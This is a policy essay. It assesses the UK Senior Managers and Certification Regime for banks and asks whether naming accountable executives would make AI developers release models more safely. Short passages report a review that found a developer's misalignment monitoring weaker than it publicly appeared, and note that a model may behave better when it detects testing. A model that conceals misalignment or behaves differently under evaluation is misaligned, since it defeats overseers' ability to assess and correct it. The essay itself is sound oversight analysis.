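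This is better evidence than the PRA's own questionnaire because the employees were judging their bosses and had no need to please a regulator. But the regime began in March 2016, so there is no earlier figure to show whether opinion was already improving. British banks were also going through other reforms, including new pay rules and the separation of retail banking from riskier business.

The mix of respondents also changed as the survey covered more staff. Suppose that agreement at the original firms had stayed at 58%, and that by 2019 staff at newer member firms made up 40% of respondents. If 78% of those staff agreed with the statement, the overall figure would have reached 66% without any firm's leaders improving. But a 20-point gap between old and new members is large, so the changing mix probably explains only part of the rise.

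The eight-point rise over three years is respectable but modest, and by the end a third of staff still did not agree that their leaders take responsibility.

### What managers said in interviews

The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* uses interviews, which can reveal what people do differently. In 2019, officials spoke to 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, and to trade associations and the regulators' own staff. The officials did not check the answers against documents.

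Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for, unlike the bankers who in 2013 claimed ignorance or hid behind committees. Firms had tightened their approval of new products, and some had become more cautious about innovation. Several described a climate of fear in the regime's early days, which had since largely gone.

The FCA was less impressed by how firms applied the regime below senior management. Most firms could not show that their method of assessing certified staff worked, and many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Most firms had begun working on their culture before the regime started. The officials concluded that the regime was mainly helping firms improve their controls, and that its link with culture was unclear.

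Many of the senior managers also worried about what "reasonable steps" meant in their own jobs. They hesitated to describe good practice and wanted the regulator to do it for them. The FCA refused to provide a full list, because no list could cover every situation.

The trade body UK Finance surveyed 60 managers at 25 institutions, but they too were judging a regime they worked under. Independent academics have asked similar questions in the UK and Australia. In Australia, Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh drew on 41 interviews in 15 organisations. Interviewees described more diligence since the banking regime began. The drawback they mentioned most often was the work of documenting reasonable steps.

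For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented the British regime or were subject to it. All seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. They had the impression that firms had put great effort into the regime in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

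Some interviewees described defensive documentation, or something close to it. *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, a blog post by Hickman and Brener, reports complaints about a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers call in lawyers or avoid risk because they fear personal liability. Others thought the regime had made people decide more conscientiously, partly because records were clearer. Both accounts can be accurate, since managers may respond differently to the same rule.

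The evidence is mostly against the prediction that personal liability would drive good candidates away. Hickman and Brener expected to hear of people demanding "danger money" to take senior jobs, but did not. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few of the others said it had made it hard to fill the head of operations role, which usually includes responsibility for technology.

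In 2023 the regulators invited comments on the regime and received 140 responses. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025), 89% agreed that it had become easier to hold individuals to account and 71% that firms had become sounder and better behaved, but only 57% that firms could discipline their staff more easily. The FCA based these figures partly on its judgment of the tone of responses that had not used its questionnaire. A minority said that some senior managers worked in silos and focused on protecting themselves.

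The article *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* offers a way to reconcile the general agreement about documents with the disagreement about culture. It treats culture as having an outer layer of tangible things and behaviour, which the regime can help regulators see. A responsibilities map cannot show whether a trader privately thinks a rule is silly. A bank can improve the outer layer without much change in what its staff believe, although some do come to believe in what they have to do every day.

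### Pay cuts and reports of misconduct

Firms can embellish their survey answers more easily than their treatment of their own executives. The PRA found that between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they had reduced somebody's variable pay. But the pay rules are older than the SMCR, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms generally considered a senior manager's responsibilities as one part of a wider appraisal and did not tie bonuses directly to them.

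Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule, whether by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 of these notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. There were about 7,850 approved senior management functions, so the PRA received roughly one senior manager notification a year for every 2,200 functions. The number of senior managers was somewhat lower than the number of functions, because one person may hold several.

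The PRA called the number of notifications modest but did not know how many to expect. Few notifications could mean that senior managers behave well, or that firms do not recognise breaches, which would fit the FCA's finding that many could not describe one. The pay figures also suggest that firms miss breaches. Firms were cutting pay after about 80 incidents a year and notifying the PRA of about 27 breaches a year. The gap is wide, although the two numbers cover different periods and an incident can justify a pay cut even if nobody broke a conduct rule.

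The regime may also discourage firms from recording breaches. To stop bad bankers moving from job to job, it requires a new employer to obtain a reference covering the previous six years, and the PRA noticed that firms were nervous about hiring anybody whose reference contained an adverse comment. A manager who knows that a formal finding could end a colleague's career may prefer to deal with the matter informally. Hickman and Brener's interviewees also said that some firms write vague references because they fear being sued by former staff.

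The approval process probably keeps some unsuitable people out, though the statistics barely show it. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications for approval and formally rejected none, but firms withdrew 98. Some presumably withdrew because the regulators had signalled doubts, and others because the candidate had changed her mind. The figures also omit anyone whom a firm decided not to put forward. Hickman, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, thinks the regime may have turned away far more people than the official record suggests.

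### Investigations and fines

The regulators' totals come from several sources, which count different people over different periods.

| Regulator and period | Cases counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| PRA, January 2016 to late 2020 | 26 individuals investigated | 16 investigations still open |
| FCA, March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 investigations under the SMCR | 1 fine, 11 closed without action |
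| FCA, January 2022 to October 2024 | 30 closed investigations of senior managers | 2 penalties or public censures, 28 closed without formal action |
| FCA, March 2016 to July 2025 | 98 investigations of suspected conduct rule breaches | 8 fines, 6 of them with bans; 22 investigations still open |

The PRA's 26 investigations are an imperfect measure of the new regime, because most of the cases the PRA had completed by then concerned breaches of older rules. The consultancy Bovill obtained the FCA's figures up to 2020 through a freedom of information request. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports Bovill's conclusion that the regime's effectiveness "remains under question".

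The FCA's total of eight fines by July 2025 excludes penalties that individuals were contesting or could still contest. Since 2022 it had also imposed 26 sanctions on individuals under the rules that the SMCR replaced. So nearly a decade after the SMCR began, the FCA was still dealing with misconduct from before it applied.

The case of Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, dominated the regime's early years. In 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter about a senior recruit and Staley's part in hiring him, and Staley tried to find out who wrote it. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job. Hickman (2023) wrote in *Reforming Bank Culture* that this was still the regime's only successful enforcement case in January 2023, and she considered the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of his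 annual earnings.

Staley was punished again, this time for approving a letter to the FCA that contained misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* recounts that in 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulators, found he had been reckless and upheld a ban and a substantial fine. The fine was smaller than the FCA had wanted. According to Umesh (2026), in *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*, the regulator proposed changing its penalty rules in June 2026 so that it could fine individuals more, after tribunals had made it reduce several sanctions, including Staley's.

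Both cases were about Staley's own conduct rather than his supervision of other people's work. A senior manager would mostly have to answer for supervision if an AI system went wrong. The fine on TSB's chief information officer concerned supervision, but such cases seem to be uncommon. In 2024 the FCA disclosed the main issue in each of its 23 open investigations of senior managers. Seven were about honesty, integrity or reputation, while only three were mainly about a senior manager's failings in the role and three more about systems and controls.

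The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) calculated that 93% of the investigations of senior managers closed since 2022 had ended without action. The FCA's chief executive had told a House of Lords committee that only a third of cases should end that way. The FCA's chair admitted to the same committee that the regulator had not been strict enough about which cases it took on.

The FCA then cut back its investigations of senior managers, opening 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. Numbers later recovered a little. *A View From The Exchange*, by the law firm Ashurst, counts seven between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives. Ashurst suspects from their roles that these people work at small firms rather than major institutions.

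Enforcement totals for the year to March 2026 do not separate the SMCR from other rules. Linklaters reports that the FCA imposed 18 fines on individuals, up from 13 the year before, while fines on firms fell from 16 to 7. The FCA says more than three-quarters of its enforcement work concerns financial crime. At the end of that year, 218 individuals were under investigation across all types of case, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood observes that the regulator still pursues relatively few people in cases about individual accountability.

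### Do few penalties mean that the regime failed?

In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, Hickman (2022) concluded that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding back a promising design. She worries that a regulator that hardly ever acts will not deter someone who stands to make a great deal of money from excessive risks. Several respondents to the 2023 consultation agreed that the threat of enforcement was losing its force.

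The regulators answer that penalties were never the regime's main purpose. The PRA describes the regime as led by supervision, and the FCA says that it should not be seen primarily as an enforcement tool, though it accepts that enforcement is necessary for deterrence. On this view, the best result would be no enforcement cases, because managers had prevented the breaches. Hickman herself acknowledged in 2023 that the lack of cases might be "a testament to the effectiveness of the regime". The people she and Brener later interviewed were divided on this, and seemed to care about enforcement mainly for the signal it sends.

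Both views predict few penalties, so counting penalties cannot show which is right. Evidence of breaches for which no manager was held accountable would help more. The FCA fined firms 23 times in the two years to March 2026, which shows that prevention has not been complete. Some of those firms may have broken rules despite a careful manager, and others may have done so before the regime covered them. The fall from 16 fines to 7 between those two years does not prove that behaviour improved, because the FCA now prefers to deal with many problems through supervision.

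The early figures are especially hard to interpret because investigations take years. The FCA investigations that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average, according to Ashurst. A case about a 2018 breach that came to light a year later could easily have ended in 2024. The single fine imposed by September 2020 is therefore weak evidence about the regime, and the eight imposed by July 2025 are better evidence.

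Even so, the threat looks weak on paper. By 2020 the regime covered almost 50,000 firms, and in the busiest recent year the FCA opened 12 investigations of senior managers, or about one for every 4,000 firms. Of the 76 conduct rule investigations it had finished by July 2025, about one in ten had led to a fine that could no longer be challenged. If the insurance manager with the AI tool faced a 10% chance of an adverse finding instead of 50%, her expected loss would fall from £2,000 a year to £400. That is less than the cost of either the checks or the file, so she would do neither if she cared only about penalties.

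Managers evidently document a great deal, so the expected fine cannot be what drives them. (The comparison is rough, since many of the managers the FCA investigated and cleared presumably had good files.) One reason may be that an investigation is itself a punishment. A manager who spends several years under suspicion may struggle to find another job, and respondents to the consultation stressed the effect on careers and wellbeing. People also tend to fear a vivid event more than its frequency warrants, and compliance departments demand records whatever the manager thinks of the odds.

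Investigations, however, are a poorly targeted punishment. When 28 out of 30 end without action, most of the distress falls on people against whom the regulator proved nothing. Managers then have less to gain from being careful, because care protects them from a fine but not from years of investigation. A file good enough to persuade the regulator not to open a case might protect them. The FCA's newer policy of opening fewer cases and finishing them sooner should help, provided that the FCA picks the right ones.

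The prevention view has some force for daily supervision. A PRA supervisor can ask a named manager every few months how she is dealing with a problem, and most supervisors say this works. This pressure does not depend on fines, but it does need supervisors who know the firm and keep asking. Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought the PRA was more consistently engaged than the FCA, which they criticised for understaffing and rapid staff turnover.

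### Bankers whose household wealth was at risk

None of the British and Australian studies compares banks under an accountability regime with similar banks outside one. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) make a similar comparison for New England between 1867 and 1880. They studied personal financial liability, not regulation, but they measured what happened to the banks.

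The managers of these banks normally owned shares in them. If a bank failed, a shareholder lost his investment and could also have to pay a further sum, up to the face value of his shares. His potential loss depended on how much property his creditors could take, which depended partly on when he had married. Under the old law, a husband took over much of his wife's property, so his creditors could take that too. During the nineteenth century, the New England states changed the law to protect the property of women who married afterwards.

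In a hypothetical case, a banker holds shares with a face value of $5,000, has $1,000 of other property, and has married a woman with $8,000. His bank fails, and he owes the full $5,000. His creditors can collect all of it if he married before the change, but only his $1,000 if he married after it, because they can't take his wife's money. Two bankers with the same job and shares could therefore face very different losses depending on when they married.

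Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. These banks were also more likely to break lending rules and to "evergreen" loans, which means renewing loans that borrowers cannot repay to avoid admitting a loss. In the long depression that began in 1873, they lost more capital and deposits.

Wedding dates were not random, and men who married after the change were probably younger on average. Younger bankers might take more risks whatever the law said. But the effect was strongest among bankers with relatively wealthy wives, the group that gained the most protection. Youth alone would not easily explain that pattern, so liability is the more likely cause. The researchers also found no sign that protecting bankers led to more investment in the surrounding counties. If caution had been depriving local businesses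 of useful loans, one would expect investment to have risen.

This is much better evidence about bankers' behaviour than any survey, but it concerns a different kind of liability from the SMCR's. A New England banker had to pay if his bank failed, and could lose his wife's money, even if he had taken reasonable steps and documented them. The SMCR penalises a manager only for her own carelessness, and the penalty tends to be a fraction of a year's income. The study therefore supports making bankers share in losses, for example by cancelling their deferred pay after harm, more directly than it supports judging managers by their conduct. A modern executive with most of her wealth in a pension and a house also has much less to lose than a banker did in 1873.

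### How much of the change is paperwork?

Some change is fairly certain. Regulators' interviews, academic studies and firms' survey answers all indicate that responsibilities are clearer, handovers are better and decisions are more fully recorded. The regime required most of this directly, so some change was to be expected.

Many senior people probably also pay closer attention to their own areas. Interviewees in both countries reported more conscientious or diligent work, and bank staff, who had no stake in praising the regime, saw their leaders take somewhat more responsibility. It is unclear how much of this the regime caused, because banks had started to reform before it began.

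The evidence on paperwork is also weak. Half of the firms reported more risk aversion, Australian managers named documentation as the main drawback, and some British managers said colleagues were protecting themselves from blame. But none of these studies measured how long managers spent on records or checked whether the best-documented firms had the best controls. The FCA did not look at documents in 2019, and the PRA's survey relied on firms' own judgments.

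Much of the reported improvement could therefore be defensive, useful or both, and the studies do not support a precise split. The staff survey and the supervisors' experience suggest that the regime produced more than paperwork, but the evaluations did not measure whether it made banks safer.

Britain introduced the regime in stages, which would allow a better test. It applied to banks from March 2016, to insurers fully from December 2018, and to most other financial firms from December 2019. A researcher could compare complaints, operating losses and rule breaches at firms covered early and firms covered late, before and after each date. If the regime prevents harm, each group should improve relative to the others after its own start date.

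The test would be difficult. Insurers had a similar but narrower regime in the meantime. Firms in the last group could prepare for years, and the pandemic began three months after they joined. Better accountability may also raise recorded breaches at first, because managers who look harder find more, so a successful regime could appear to have made conduct worse. Large losses are so rare that even a sharp reduction might not be detectable for a decade.

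The 2026 reforms offer another chance to test this, since they relax some requirements and may remove others. In 2025 the FCA said it planned to judge its part of the reforms by compliance costs, how often firms submit Statements of Responsibilities, how many firms are under the strictest requirements, and how many questions firms ask about the rules. It expects standards of governance and accountability to stay as high as before, but its list includes no measure of misconduct, losses or harm to customers that would reveal a decline.

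## Would personal accountability make AI companies deploy more safely?

British supervisors can call the senior manager responsible for a bank's technology when they have concerns about it, but regulators with concerns about an AI developer usually have no equivalent manager to call because AI-specific laws place nearly all their duties on companies.

### What AI laws ask of individuals

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The company owes these duties and pays the penalty for breaking them, and no executive has to sign anything.

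Executives could still become liable indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to pass those reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so a report that an executive read and disregarded could become a "red flag" in a later lawsuit over Delaware's duty of oversight.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to the banking model. One draft would have required a developer's chief technology officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later (Goodwin, 2025).

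New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor first signed required each large developer to designate a senior employee responsible for compliance, according to CIO Dive. That version penalised the company, not the designated employee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a March 2026 amendment brought the Act closer to SB 53. SB 53 does not require developers to designate such an employee.

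The European Union's AI Act requires companies to choose particular people, but not executives. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation owes the duty, and the overseer may be junior. A hospital could appoint one radiologist to oversee 10,000 automated scan reports a year, which would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The requirement for authority gives her some protection, because a radiologist who cannot take the system out of service has little authority. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

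A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at each level of the company, including senior management. This resembles a bank's responsibilities map, but the code creates no penalties for the managers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal proposals, none of which is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office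 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties and emergency powers. Neither document describes personal duties for executives.

The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since its introduction. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. An outside auditor would check every year whether a large developer had designated senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough authority to do so. The lead auditor would have to sign the report, but nobody at the developer would be required to.

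Under that version, individuals would face punishment only in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to suspend a dangerous model, anyone who willfully broke the order, or willfully directed someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. That penalty gives executives a strong reason to obey the order but little reason to prevent the emergency.

The July bill also contains something like a non-delegable duty. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could subcontract parts of its assessment but would remain "fully responsible" for them. The bill would protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An organisation could therefore lose its licence because of a careless subcontractor, but victims could not normally claim compensation from the organisation.

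### Laws that reach managers

Other laws already make individuals answer for technology. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company behind a self-driving vehicle to nominate an individual to answer for the safety information it gives the government. If the company gives false or misleading information, or withholds information that matters to safety, both the company and the nominated individual can be guilty of an offence. The individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

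The nominated individual is responsible for the accuracy of the information, not for every crash. That gives her a strong reason to keep the company's records accurate, but an accurate record can still be vague. TSB's supplier may have been sincere when it wrote that it felt "comfortable" about unfinished tests. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

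The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge of it up to date. National regulators can penalise individual members where national law holds them responsible. DORA covers an insurer's claims tool because the tool is part of the insurer's technology.

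Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the management bodies of organisations in sectors such as energy and health to approve security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable for breaches of the rules. The managers of a French hospital, for example, could be held liable for neglect that let a hacker alter its scan-reading system. The directive would not help a patient if the system missed their tumour without having been hacked.

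DORA and NIS2 both give the main responsibility to the board as a group. They make it harder for a board to say that technology is somebody else's job, but a director can still say that it was mainly another director's responsibility. British MPs complained in 2013 that bankers had hidden behind this kind of collective decision, and the UK introduced the SMCR in response.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

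A legislature could fairly easily copy the SMCR's statements of responsibilities into an AI law, but the arrangements that gave them force would be harder to copy.

| Arrangement | UK banks | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needed to operate | No general licence in the US or EU |
| Approval of managers | Regulator approves senior managers before they start, apart from short-term cover | None |
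| Standing supervisors | Question named managers regularly | New York is creating an office; the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies |
| Deferred pay | Pay rules hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses | No legal requirement |
| Settled standards | Detailed rules on capital, controls and outsourcing | Mostly frameworks that developers write for themselves |

Licensing matters because a bank that loses its authorisation has to stop trading, so its board takes its supervisor's concerns seriously. No American statute yet requires AI developers to hold a licence, but the government already has some say over releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Prior approval of managers probably matters less, because few candidates fail and there is no agreement yet on what qualifies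 a person to run safety at an AI developer.

The most promising development on supervision is in New York, where, according to Davis Polk, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers. It requires each firm's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer to sign a yearly cybersecurity filing in which they certify compliance or admit where the firm fell short. Its staff are therefore used to asking named people to account for technology, although examining a frontier model needs different expertise.

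Executives at AI developers often own shares in their company, which would lose value after a scandal but gain value after a successful launch. Deferred pay, by contrast, has already been earned, so the executive can only lose it.

The lack of settled standards is the biggest obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but a framework mainly commits a company to its own methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because its evaluations and audits relied on methods that do not yet exist. The institute counted roughly five frontier developers, so a regulator asking what a reasonable manager would have done must compare an executive with those at about four competitors, all of whom may be doing too little.

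### What reviewers found behind a safety argument

In early 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage, and examined how well the report's arguments supported its conclusions. METR saw an unredacted copy dated 11 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies.

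In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

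An executive who had signed such a report would have reached a conclusion that independent reviewers also thought probable. She would also pass a test based on outcomes, since no harm had occurred. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion could become false with the next model, even if the safeguards and the wording of the report stay the same. A reviewer who asks why the risk is low can warn her about this.

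A regulator that read only the redacted public version would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than METR did. Outside testers of a safety argument therefore need access to the evidence that the company least wants to publish, such as examples of what its monitoring missed.

METR could not compel Anthropic to change anything or delay a release. It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher level of risk. That makes the review less reassuring. It would also make a penalty hard to justify, because if specialists with inside access are not confident in their own tests, a court would struggle to say which test a reasonable executive should have demanded.

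### Would a named executive help?

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. Two days before the launch, a safety engineer finds that it sometimes pays forged invoices. She tells her manager, whose target is the launch date, and he decides the fix can wait for the next version. If an executive is personally accountable for the agent's payments, the engineer knows whom to write to. The executive has a reason to read the message and side with the safety team, because her own career is at stake and she may later have to explain why she ignored the warning.

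At TSB, the board never heard that the IT staff had agreed to test only one data centre. The evidence on banks modestly supports the idea that making named people accountable helps, although no study showed that harm fell.

One objection is that personal accountability would lead executives to reject useful systems. In the scan example, the AI system missed 18 fewer cancers a year than the radiologists. But if an executive answers personally for the AI system's mistakes and nobody in particular answers for the radiologists', she takes less personal risk by keeping the radiologists. This problem arises largely because the duty covers only the AI system. If she answers for the whole scan-reading service, whether people or AI read the scans, she also has to explain why she kept a method that missed more cancers.

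Evidence from banking gives little support to the fear that good people would refuse jobs with personal accountability. AI developers may be different because their executives would answer for judgments that specialists disagree about. The people most worried about safety might also be the first to refuse. A refusal or resignation could be a useful warning to a regulator, but only if the regulator learns the reasons for it.

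Scapegoating is a more serious worry. A developer could name its head of safety as the accountable person, even though she writes the risk assessments and the chief executive decides when to launch. If a launch went wrong, she would take the blame for a decision she may have opposed. Under the July FRONTIER bill, auditors would at least assess whether the designated people have real power. A stricter rule would assume that whoever can overrule the safety team is responsible, whatever the organisation chart shows.

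Critics also argue that personal duties distract from making companies pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. This goes beyond California's AB 316, which only stops defendants from blaming the AI. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

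The critics are right about compensation. A fine on an executive does not compensate victims, and no executive could pay for a catastrophe. A developer and its insurers might pay for part of one, and an insurer that expects to pay has reason to ask about safety. But even a company liable for everything needs its engineers' warnings to reach somebody who can act on them, and a named executive can help with that. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for penalising employees as well as firms applies here, provided that somebody can observe whether the executive took care. Legislatures therefore don't entirely have to choose between company and personal liability, although one that had time for only one of them would protect victims better by starting with the company.

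### Designing a regime for AI

The named executive needs the power to stop a system without asking permission. Otherwise she answers for something she cannot control. But if monitoring raises 40 alarms a year, one of them real, and each halt lasts six hours, customers lose the system for ten days a year, and she would soon hesitate to use the power. Partial halts would disrupt customers less. The Commerce Secretary could restrict particular uses or users under the July FRONTIER bill, and a developer could let its executive block payments to new suppliers while the invoice agent keeps paying the rest. Customers would also need a way to do the work themselves during a halt.

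**Pay that depends on outcomes.** Suppose that fixing the invoice agent would delay its launch by a month, cost the executive $200,000 of her bonus, and cut the chance of serious harm in the first year from 5% to 1%. If she loses her deferred pay whenever serious harm occurs, the fix is worth it to her only if that pay exceeds $5 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.04). Some executives at large developers could have that much at stake.

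Deferred pay would not give her enough reason to prevent a catastrophe. If the fix cuts the chance from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, she would need to have $2 billion at risk. Deferred pay can therefore discourage fairly common harms, but preventing rare disasters requires checks before release. As in the insurance example, deferred pay also discourages executives from looking for harm. Taking less from those who report a problem themselves would help, but it would mean some leniency towards people who had been careless.

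Outside testers need to compare a company's safety file with the system it describes and see the evidence the company has withheld from the public, which creates a risk of leaks. The July FRONTIER bill would let developers impose security rules on auditors, such as review on the company's premises and limits on taking notes. It would also forbid developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result. But a developer would still choose its auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

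Government testers would not have that problem, but they could be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five developers. It also warns that, under the framework it criticised, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Private auditors may be scarce. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

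Testing also misses rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Software can run that many, but somebody has to choose realistic tasks, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

Incident reports let a regulator compare companies and question the named executive about a small failure before a large one happens. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. An executive who fears blame can delay the start of the 72 hours by not investigating. She has less reason to avoid investigating if a prompt report counts in her favour and failing to investigate is a breach of her own duty.

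Reporting takes staff time during an emergency, and a regulator with too few people to read the reports would gain little from them. Secrecy is another drawback. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to CalMatters. That makes companies more willing to be frank, but customers and competitors may not learn about a fault that also affects them. A regulator could publish what went wrong without naming the company, but with only about five frontier developers, many readers would guess which one it was.
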